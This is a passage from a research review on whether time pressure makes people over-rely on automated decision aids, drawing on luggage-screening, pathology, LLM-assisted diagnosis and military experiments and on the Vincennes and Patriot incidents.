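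That explanation fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second group. On a variant of the sensitivity measure d′, the aid alone scored 2.59. People scored 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5, averaged over aided and unaided bags. The hurried group was worse than the aid at telling which bags held a weapon, and might have gained by relying on it more. They may not have known this, because they saw only their overall score after each block. The aid's modest reliability also can't be the whole explanation. Later luggage experiments by Rieger and Manzey included a highly reliable aid, and it did not reduce the deadline's effect when its advice came first.

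The response criterion, which is lower when people are readier to call a bag a threat, provides another test. The aid gave many false alarms and few misses, and it lowered the criterion from −0.101 to −0.204. If hurried people had relied on it more, this shift should have been larger at 5 seconds, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.58). The deadline itself made people less willing to report a weapon, raising the criterion from −0.244 to −0.048, although the rule that counted missing answers as "clear" probably explains some of this.

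All of these results describe 45 of the 48 participants. The researchers excluded three people, all from the 5-second group, who had either not responded at all or, in the second half of the session, had answered without uncovering any of the image. Someone who answers without looking could be guessing or could have given up, but uncritical acceptance of the aid's advice would look the same if the aid was available at the time. If all three were following the aid, an eighth of the hurried group had stopped checking, and the published averages would not show it. Another participant, whom the researchers kept in most of the analyses, never searched a weapon-free bag when the aid was available.

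The analysis is also limited because it compared bags screened with the aid to bags screened without it, and did not separate cases where the aid was right from cases where it was wrong. Hurried people could therefore have followed more of the aid's correct and incorrect advice with little change in their average accuracy. Each person also saw only two weapons that the aid had missed, which is far too few to show whether a deadline makes people accept a false all-clear.

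People did become selective about where they looked. In 70% of the bags with a weapon, it lay in the same quarter of the image, and participants could learn this during the task. With 10 seconds, they found weapons equally well wherever they were. With 5 seconds, they did 4.8 percentage points better when the weapon was in the usual quarter. Rieger and colleagues suggest that time pressure encouraged people to search by rule of thumb. Hurried people can evidently direct their attention towards likely places, and miss things elsewhere as a result. But they learned this pattern from the bags, so the result doesn't show that they could work out which of the aid's signals most needed checking.

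### When the aid marks the wrong place

The circles and frames in that experiment referred to the whole bag, but many airports use systems that mark a particular area, which can affect where screeners look as well as what they decide. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. The aid searched for explosives and drew a red frame around any suspicious area. It caught 75% of the bombs and raised a false alarm on 7% of the other images. Screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the aid was not designed to detect.

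In some groups, the aid sometimes put a frame around a harmless object when the bag held a gun or knife somewhere else, an error the researchers call a miscue. Screeners missed more knives when the aid gave miscues. The expected explanation is that the frame draws attention and disrupts the search of the rest of the bag, especially for objects that are hard to spot.

A screener can therefore reject the aid's claim and still make a mistake because of it. For example, they might examine the framed object, correctly decide that it is not a bomb, and clear the bag without noticing the knife. Because they disagreed with the aid, a measure of agreement would count them as independent of it. Selective checking carries the same risk if people check only what the aid has pointed out.

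Everyone had 15 seconds per image, so the experiment does not show what a shorter deadline would do. A shorter deadline might make miscues more harmful by leaving less time to search outside the frame. It could also lead experienced screeners to dismiss frames more quickly.

### Busy periods at an airport

At a real checkpoint, the pressure comes more from the number of bags waiting than from a time limit on each bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed 41 screeners at an international airport for four months. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. With special permission, 22 of the screeners worked for up to an hour, while the other 19 kept to the usual limit. The screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had 20 seconds per image, but took less than 4 seconds on average.

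The researchers could measure misses because the airport's software inserts pictures of weapons and other prohibited items into images of real bags. The two groups found almost the same share of these items, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the group that worked longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners sped up and found fewer items as the session went on. Buser and colleagues cite similar results from a 2016 study at another airport, where screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute had a hit rate of 94% at the start, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

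Screeners who worked longer sessions also sent a smaller share of bags for a manual search as time passed and workload rose. Buser and colleagues think the screeners unconsciously changed how they worked in order to save mental effort. Similarly, hurried novices in the luggage experiment searched faster, missed more weapons and became less willing to report one.

But the airport data cannot show whether screeners had become worse at recognising threats or had begun to demand more evidence before stopping a bag. The researchers would have needed the false-alarm rate to tell which, but they knew only how many bags the screeners had rejected, and some of those did contain a forbidden item, such as a bottle of water.

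Workload is also hard to separate from the screeners' own pace. Buser and colleagues measured it as the number of images a person had analysed per minute since the session began. That number rises when the queue is long, but also when a screener chooses to hurry, so high workload and fast decisions are partly linked by definition. Choosing to hurry could also explain part of the link between workload and misses, although the analysis controlled for stable differences between screeners and for the time of day. Those stable differences explained over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as workload, time on task and the other measured factors combined.

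The study did not examine automated advice, so it can't show whether screeners relied on an aid more when they were busy. Researchers could test this with the airport's software, which already inserts pictures of weapons into the images. They could have it also place false warnings on harmless bags, then compare how screeners treat those bags in quiet and busy periods.

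## Reading the evidence from medicine

Doctors, like airport screeners, often have to hurry because other cases are waiting. Researchers have studied how doctors respond to wrong computer advice, but have seldom compared the same doctors with and without a deadline. The main exception is an experiment with pathologists.

### Ten seconds to estimate a tumour

Pathologists routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA to work, and direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates this percentage, the test may miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment.

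Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each person estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a real cell-detection program, was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially overestimated or underestimated the percentage in the others.

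In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) gave half of the images in each round a 10-second countdown. They calculated that entering an estimate takes at least seven seconds, but pilot participants found a seven-second limit too short, so the researchers used the average time of the fastest pilot participant. When three quarters of the time had passed, the program blurred the image and the AI's output. It still accepted late answers, so the limit restricted how long participants could see this information more than how long they could think.

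*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* and the two papers on automation bias describe the same experiment. In all three, 31 people began and 28 finished, and the task, the images and the countdown are the same. The two 2024 papers even report identical reliance scores. They therefore count as one piece of evidence, whose main results are these:

| | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
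| Average error without the AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the person's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The countdown made unaided estimates slightly worse, so it did put people under some pressure. It worsened estimates less when people had the AI, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.46), so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI reduced the effect of the deadline.

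### Equal numbers of errors, but larger ones

To count overturned judgments, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), someone who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, someone switched from wrong to right in agreement with the AI. The AI reduced the average error, even though more of these switches were to the wrong side than to the correct one.

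Half of the 38 cases occurred under the countdown and half without it, which is weak evidence that the deadline made no difference. With so few cases, the true rate under time pressure could be anywhere from roughly half to nearly double the rate without it. The threshold also excludes many changes. A pathologist who moves from a correct 60% to a wrong 35% on the AI's advice has made a large error, but the case doesn't count because both figures are above 25%.

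The finding that errors were larger under time pressure is also uncertain. The gap of 8.4 percentage points is only about 1.35 times its standard error, even if we treat the 38 cases as independent. Rosbach and colleagues report the gap descriptively, without a significance test.

The evidence that people gave the advice more weight is stronger. The average normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017). However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the measure also includes changes unrelated to the advice. Suppose the right answer is 20%, a pathologist says 20% in the first round, and the AI says 40%. If the pathologist ignores the AI but happens to say 30% two weeks later, the normalised weight is 0.5, and the case counts as an overturned judgment. Pathologists differ widely on this task, so one person's estimates probably also vary between occasions,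 especially under a deadline.

The weights in the last two rows of the table come from a regression that predicts a person's final estimate from their earlier estimate and the AI's. Random changes affect these weights less but can still distort them. A hurried first estimate is a poorer guide to what the same person would think two weeks later, so the regression will give it less weight and may give more to the AI's estimate, which is often close to the truth.

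Even if the pathologists did rely on the AI more, they may have been right to, because the countdown made their own estimates worse but not the AI's. They also gave poor advice less weight, although they did not ignore it. This suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, but it doesn't show that they checked selectively, because the researchers did not record what the pathologists examined.

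Experience seems to have mattered at least as much as the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants by years in the profession, and the normalised weight fell by about 0.06 from each group to the next more experienced one. In their model, the weight is therefore about 0.12 lower for pathologists with more than 15 years of experience than for those with 5 to 10 years, which is twice the difference that the countdown made.

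### Did time pressure weaken confirmation bias?

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports a result that seems more hopeful. Rosbach and colleagues examined wrong final estimates and found that people stayed closer to the AI's figure when it was closer to their own first estimate. They interpret this as confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports existing beliefs. The link was weaker under time pressure, with a coefficient of 0.56 compared with 0.65 without it.

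This is probably the increase in reliance again, in another form. If a person gives the advice a fixed weight w, then:

advice − final estimate = (1 − w) × (advice − first estimate)

The coefficient is therefore 1 − w, even for someone with no confirmation bias. A fall in the coefficient from 0.65 to 0.56 corresponds to a rise in w from 0.35 to 0.44, similar to the rise from 0.41 to 0.48 in the table. The researchers recognised that fixed weights could produce such a link, so they ran a second analysis to rule this out for the experiment as a whole. But they used only the first analysis to compare the timed and untimed estimates, and that analysis cannot distinguish weaker confirmation bias from greater reliance.

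### Searching a simulated medical image

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey gave people a simpler task. Participants searched a simulated medical image for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. They uncovered the image with the mouse, which let the researchers record what they checked. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other.

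Both experiments gave the same results. Time pressure made people without the aid worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but did not have this effect on people with the aid. People searched less when hurried, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations.

Yet person and aid together always did worse than the aid alone would have, whether time pressure was high or low. Participants must therefore have overruled the aid too often, or in the wrong cases. They searched too little to verify its advice properly, but still trusted what they saw enough to reject some of that advice. As the checking formula predicts, checking a reliable aid incompletely can be worse than not checking it at all.

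In the same researchers' earlier luggage experiments, by contrast, a highly reliable aid did not offset time pressure when its advice came first. This difference weakens any general claim that a good aid protects hurried people, and it shows how much results can depend on details of the task, even when the methods are similar.

### Looking up an answer in three minutes

A doctor who uses a search engine still has to find an article, read it and decide what follows from it. A trial of a search engine can therefore show how a deadline affects the kind of checking doctors would need to do on advice from an automated aid.

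van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, asked 109 people 16 clinical questions. Most were final-year medical students, and only 24 were physicians or nurses. One question was whether a patient who had just had a heart attack could safely start nicotine replacement therapy. Participants first answered from their own knowledge. They then answered the same questions again after searching the medical literature for up to 3, 6 or 9 minutes.

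| Time pressure that participants reported | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

The paper's abstract gives gains of 6% under high pressure and 32% under low pressure, which do not match these figures from its results. Under high pressure, people corrected fewer of their wrong answers (errors caught, in the checking formula) and more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one (correct answers spoiled).

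The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the researchers grouped the answers by how much time pressure people reported after each question, not by the time limit. Someone who quickly found a clear answer would probably report less pressure than someone who found nothing. Difficult questions could therefore cause both the wrong answers and the feeling of pressure. Comparing the 3-, 6- and 9-minute limits would avoid this problem, because the researchers assigned them.

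The trial also can't show whether busy clinicians skip searching altogether, because participants had to search and van der Vegt and colleagues discarded the 85 answers given without a search. Their protocol describes an earlier study that comes closer to this question. Under time pressure, 34 general practitioners in Greece asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly, even though they had no decision aid to rely on.

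### What the medical reviews cover

The older medical reviews provide little direct evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance on automation. The expectation is reasonable, and writers on patient safety often treat it as established. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* says that people's preference for the least mental effort is likely to matter more under heavy workloads and time pressure. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) goes further and says that recent reviews confirm that automation bias is more common when decisions are hurried.

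The best-known review, by Kate Goddard and colleagues in 2012, found that clinicians abandoned correct decisions to follow wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Rosbach and colleagues identify five of the studies behind such figures and point out that those studies did not examine how circumstances affect this bias. In at least two of the five, clinicians looked up information rather than receiving a recommendation. In one of these two, participants had 10 minutes per question, but nobody enforced the limit.

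Another commonly cited figure is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues attribute it to a 2017 meta-analysis by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, whereas Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) attributes it to a 2014 experiment by Goddard and colleagues. Whichever is right, the figure does not measure the effect of a deadline.

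In the 2014 experiment, clinicians prescribed for 20 hypothetical patients and then saw simulated advice, which could be right or wrong. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, set out to investigate six influences, including time pressure. But later writers cite this research as showing that wrong advice led doctors to abandon correct prescriptions, not for a comparison of hurried and unhurried doctors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested the effects of task complexity and interruptions, which can make work harder but are not the same as a shorter deadline.

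The rates in these reviews can also understate the harm of wrong advice, because they often include cases in which the advice was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. After ten correct suggestions to build trust, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Averaged over all 40 mammograms, these drops are only 18 and 11 percentage points. An overall rate of 7% to 11% may therefore reflect a much stronger effect in the cases where the aid is wrong.

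### Alerts that interrupt a prescription

Hospital software often gives advice as an alert, which warns a doctor about a prescription they have already chosen. *Temporal and other factors that influence the time doctors take to prescribe* (2014) found that alerts affected how long doctors took to prescribe, as did the doctors' experience and surroundings. The paper recommends showing appropriate alerts at a suitable point in the doctor's work.

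The study measured speed, not whether busy doctors override more alerts. A link between workload and overrides would also be hard to interpret, because busy wards may have sicker patients who need unusual prescriptions, and these could trigger more alerts that a doctor is right to dismiss. Researchers would have to compare responses to similar alerts, for similar patients, in quiet and busy periods.

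If hurried doctors do ignore more alerts, this need not contradict the laboratory findings. Accepting an aid's answer saves effort, but accepting an alert usually creates work, because the doctor has to reconsider the order and perhaps find another drug. Dismissing the alert is therefore usually quicker. The alert also arrives after the doctor has decided, as the advice does in an advice-second experiment, where less time for the final decision usually made people keep their own answer.

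A doctor who dismisses most alerts may still depend on the system to warn them when something is seriously wrong. In the terms used in alarm research, a hurried doctor could comply too little and rely too much at the same time, and counting overrides would detect only the first problem.

Clinicians sometimes trust a display even when they have seen evidence against it. PSQH describes a case in which a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in place of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse noticed that the drug cabinet's display disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but trusted the display. More time might have helped the nurse resolve the conflict, but the nurse had already found the evidence that could expose the mistake.

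### Wrong diagnoses from language models

Recent trials test chatbots and other aids built on large language models, which can give a diagnosis with a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

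Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That figure averages all six cases, three of which were unaltered. If scores on those three were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The difference arose even though using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted it.

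The trial had no group without AI advice, so the difference between the two groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The trial also did not test time pressure, because both groups had the same 75 minutes. That limit was probably not very tight, so physicians can evidently follow bad advice when they have time to check it. It allowed 12.5 minutes per case, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar 2024 trial in which physicians took about nine.

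The 2024 trial showed the opposite failure, with physicians apparently making little use of a language model's better answers. Those with access to the model scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A deadline that pushed physicians to follow the model might have raised their scores, but it would have lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan who received planted errors.

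*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included a better baseline for shared mistakes. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, choosing up to three diagnoses for each. In some consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on; in the others, it produced them but the doctor could not see them.

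The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's choices 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors' first choice matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore probably have occurred without seeing it. The remaining 17 points may reflect over-reliance, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

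Cusacovich and colleagues measured the length of consultations but did not vary it experimentally. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer on average. In a clinic with fixed appointment lengths, an aid like this could create time pressure, because doctors would have to shorten another part of the visit or spend less time considering its suggestions.

Doctors under time pressure may also have more to gain from a language model's advice. *The PERFORM Study* compared language models with medical residents, who answered obstetrics and gynaecology questions without the models' help. Residents answered 73.2% correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one, while the models scored 76.9% and 67.5%, so the models' lead grew from less than 4 points to almost 18. For residents under the time limit, following a model's answer would usually have been the better choice, even if they had no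 time to check it.

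## Reading the evidence from military command tasks

Several experiments with simulated military tasks have varied the deadline, so they test the effect of time pressure more directly than most of the medical trials do. Inquiries into real accidents add evidence of what crews did when they had only minutes or seconds to decide.

### Ninety seconds to replan a strike

Boussemart and colleagues asked people to match Tomahawk cruise missiles on various ships to a list of missions. Each mission needed a missile with the right warhead and navigation equipment. Within those limits, participants were supposed to put high-priority missions first, choose missiles with a good chance of hitting the target, and prefer ships that were due back in port soon. They could build the plan by hand or ask an automated planner for one. The planner's matches always met these requirements but were usually not the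 best possible, and participants knew this.

Each participant planned two strikes and had five minutes for each, which people in pilot tests had found comfortable. During one strike, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan. The analysis covered only 16 people, mostly MIT students, after software faults spoiled the data from two others.

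The new orders doubled the odds that a participant would call the planner more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half of the participants would have called it at least once without new orders, doubling the odds would raise that share to two thirds (54% to 77% across the confidence interval). Plan quality did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to reduce quality, or that the planner made up for the lost time.

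Boussemart and colleagues found no significant difference in calls to the planner before the new orders arrived, which makes it unlikely that one scenario was simply harder. But the new orders gave people more planning to do, so the extra calls do not necessarily mean they were more willing to delegate. Someone who always calls the planner once per plan would call it once in the calm scenario and twice in the other.

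The researchers also checked whether time pressure changed how people worked. They counted three common sequences of mouse actions, which together covered about 85% of all interactions. In one sequence, a participant chose a criterion, called the planner and then evaluated the match it proposed. None of the sequences became significantly more or less common under pressure. The experiment therefore found no sign that hurried people stopped looking at the planner's output, but with 16 participants it could have detected only a large change.

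Calls to the planner increased on average, but several people who failed to use it said afterwards that they had been under too much pressure to think of it. Those who had tried to perfect their plan by hand seemed to suffer most from the new orders. By contrast, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer considered the planner's solution good enough.

The best result under time pressure came from a participant who ran the automated planner after the new orders arrived and then changed the assignment of two missiles. He accepted most of the plan and spent his remaining time on a small part of it. This resembles selective checking, but one person's success may be luck. Participants generally did better in their second scenario, so they were still learning the task. People trained in strike planning might have remembered more readily to use the automated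 planner.

### Twelve seconds to accept or reject advice

Because that planner never broke the fixed requirements, the experiment could not show whether a deadline makes people accept wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used an aid that made mistakes. It recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, and participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept that vehicle or choose the other. The best choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change these figures.

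With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. Salatino and colleagues describe the result as a lower rate of detecting the aid's errors. People would miss more errors if they accepted the advice uncritically, but also if they checked it badly because they were in a hurry. How they treated correct advice would show which explanation is right.

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. People with enough time accept 90% of its correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, so they choose the right vehicle on 84% of missions. Under a deadline, they might accept the advice without checking it on a third of missions, or they might check every recommendation but less well.

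| | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 40% | 10% | 84% |
| Deadline, a third of checks skipped | 60% | 7% | 83% |
| Deadline, every check made but less well | 60% | 20% | 72% |

People accept the same share of wrong advice in both deadline cases. When they skip checks, their overall score hardly changes, because they also stop rejecting some correct advice. Poorer checks therefore explain a clear fall in accuracy more easily than greater deference does, although both may have contributed to Tatasciore and Loft's result.

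They also varied how much of the aid's reasoning people could see. The fuller display improved accuracy, but the shorter deadline still reduced it, probably because people needed time to check the display. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, describe a version of the task in which bar graphs showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the symbol for rain was missing from the graph. The display saved people some arithmetic, but to catch this error they still had to compare the graph with the map and notice the missing symbol.

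The fuller display seems mainly to have helped people accept correct advice. In an analysis that combined six of this group's experiments, people who saw it accepted more correct recommendations and were more inclined to agree with the aid, but they were not significantly better at rejecting wrong recommendations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the same pattern for the experiment with the two deadlines. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while giving little protection against accepting wrong advice, which is what critics of automation fear most.

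### Choosing which advice to check

In the 2025 experiments, participants could sometimes choose whether to open the fuller display. In the second experiment, 88 students opened it on 43% of missions, and 21 of them never did. In the first, people checked selectively, opening it more often for missions they found difficult. However, participants were no more accurate overall when they had the choice than when the display was fixed.

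The 2024 experiment on transparency had a similar result. For some of the 131 students, the aid labelled its advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students took longer over the less confident advice and rejected more of it, whether it was right or wrong, so the labels did not improve overall accuracy.

The stakes may also affect what people check. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they used it. They checked more often and rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more. In the 2025 experiments, however, people did not open the fuller display more often when the stakes were higher. None of these experiments compared different deadlines, so although they show that people can ration their checks, they do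 not show whether people still do so when hurried.

In another simulated drone task, the program accepted the aid's answer if a participant did nothing. In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017) gave 24 students 5 or 10 seconds to check which objects an aid had marked as targets. The aid was right 40% of the time in some sessions and 80% in others. With 5 seconds, accuracy was about 85% at both levels of reliability, so participants must have corrected many of the weaker aid's mistakes. They took less than 3 seconds per image on average even when they had 10, so the 5-second limit may not have put them under much pressure. With a tighter limit, participants who ran out of time would appear to have accepted the advice, as could happen after a green signal in the luggage experiment.

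### Four seconds to decide on a drone strike

In an experiment at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, Salatino and colleagues gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. An attack was clearly justified in some cases and clearly wrong in others. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could put allied troops at risk. In half of the experiment, an AI gave a recommendation after participants had seen the details but before they made their final decision.

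Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. But the only factor they report as affecting the rate of attacks is the type of case. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was justified, 2% of those where it was wrong and 60% of the dilemmas.

This does not prove that they relied on the AI equally at both speeds. In the clear cases, advice could change almost no decisions. In the dilemmas, the rate of attacks could stay the same even if people followed the AI more often, provided it recommended attacking in some cases and holding back in others. Measuring reliance would require comparing each decision with the recommendation that preceded it.

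Time pressure did lower participants' sense of responsibility. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 73.3 on average with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with 4, and the drop was larger in the dilemmas. Ratings also fell from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues interpret the deadline's effect as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. But the comparison between deadlines combines decisions made with and without the AI, and people may feel less responsible for a choice they had little time to consider even when no machine advised them. The difference between deadlines is also small, at about 2.4 points on a 200-point scale.

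### Stress without a deadline

A short deadline limits what people can do and puts them under stress, and either could change how they treat advice. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested the effect of stress alone. They reasoned that hurried people, such as those in the drone target-detection studies by Rice and colleagues, might depend more on an aid because they lack time rather than because they are stressed.

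The 80 participants came from the US Naval Postgraduate School, and 75 were on active duty. Half went through a 15-minute procedure designed to make them feel judged and not in control, while the others did a harmless version. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol and anxiety questionnaire scores confirmed that the procedure worked. Everyone then predicted which of three numbers would come next in a sequence, saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Two AIs took turns making the predictions. The researchers described both as about 90% reliable, but one was right only 60% of the time.

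McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as how often people adopted the AI's answer when it differed from their own. Stress had no significant effect on reliance across the whole group, but stressed participants reported more trust in both AIs. McGuire and Bernkopf had predicted that stress would increase reliance and leave trust unchanged.

Some subgroups did show a difference. Among men who did not know they would be paid for correct answers, those under stress relied less on the better AI (p = 0.034), but men who knew about the payment showed no such effect. These differences come from a few of many possible comparisons, so they could easily be due to chance.

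These results give some support to the view that lack of time matters more than the stress it causes. The evidence is limited because COVID closures left the researchers with fewer participants than they wanted, so they could have missed a modest effect. The stress also came from a social ordeal before the task, whereas for a crew under attack it comes from the decision itself.

Participants took longer to reject advice than to follow it, as in the first aircraft-conflict experiment, so a strict deadline might prevent some rejections even among calm people.

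### The USS Vincennes

Official inquiries can show how real crews used their systems, but they usually follow disasters. They rarely examine crews who correctly dismissed a false alarm under the same pressure. The cases below therefore show how errors happened but not how common they are.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and had less than a minute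 to decide once the aircraft was about ten miles away.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft accurately. Its data showed a steady climb along a commercial route and a transponder code that matched the airliner's. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do so. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder but apparently left the equipment set to the area around the airfield. It picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. The code never appeared again, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the label remained for about four minutes.

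Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without looking at the read-out on his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He later said of the colleagues who had reported the descent, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain could not see the altitude on the large screens in front of him and relied on what his officers told him.

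The adviser accepted his colleagues' claim without checking the system, which had the correct information, so his error was not automation bias. He would have caught the mistake if he had relied more on the system and less on his colleagues. The F-14 label comes closer to automation bias, because it began with a real signal on a display and nobody established where that signal had come from. But the equipment supplied only a code, from which the crew inferred that the aircraft was an F-14.

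Time pressure explains these two errors to different degrees. Investigators put the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds, but the crew had several minutes to question the label. The gunboats also distracted them, and they had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack that weekend. Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that such expectations had led the crew member to misperceive data that did not fit. This explanation is plausible, but the experts reached it afterwards, to explain why the crew's memories did not match the recorded data.

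The captain weighed what he was told against other evidence. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited because the ship had not detected the electronic signals he expected from an attacker. He fired once the aircraft was too close for him to wait any longer.

Senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The commander of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive. Both considered the captain's decision reasonable given what he had been told and how little time he had.

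### The Patriot shootdowns

US Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two allied aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. On 22 March they hit a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed both of its crew. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two more Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot. For the Tornado, the British inquiry provides evidence of what the display showed and what the operators checked. Counting the F/A-18 case as another example of uncritical acceptance would require the same kind of evidence, not just the involvement of the same weapon.

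The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises that inquiry. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

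Accounts of the accident differ on where the mistake began. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that the operators fired after their system had misclassified it. FlightGlobal's account is more informative because it shows that the crew were following wrong advice from an aid.

The operators queried the aircraft before following the system's classification, but the query could not reveal the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, simpler method of identification. The system had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the operators were checking its conclusion against part of the evidence that had produced it. An observer who recorded only whether they made a check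 would have missed this.

The crew could not easily get better evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles also made false alarms more likely, because they covered weapons from around the world and not just those that Iraq was likely to have.

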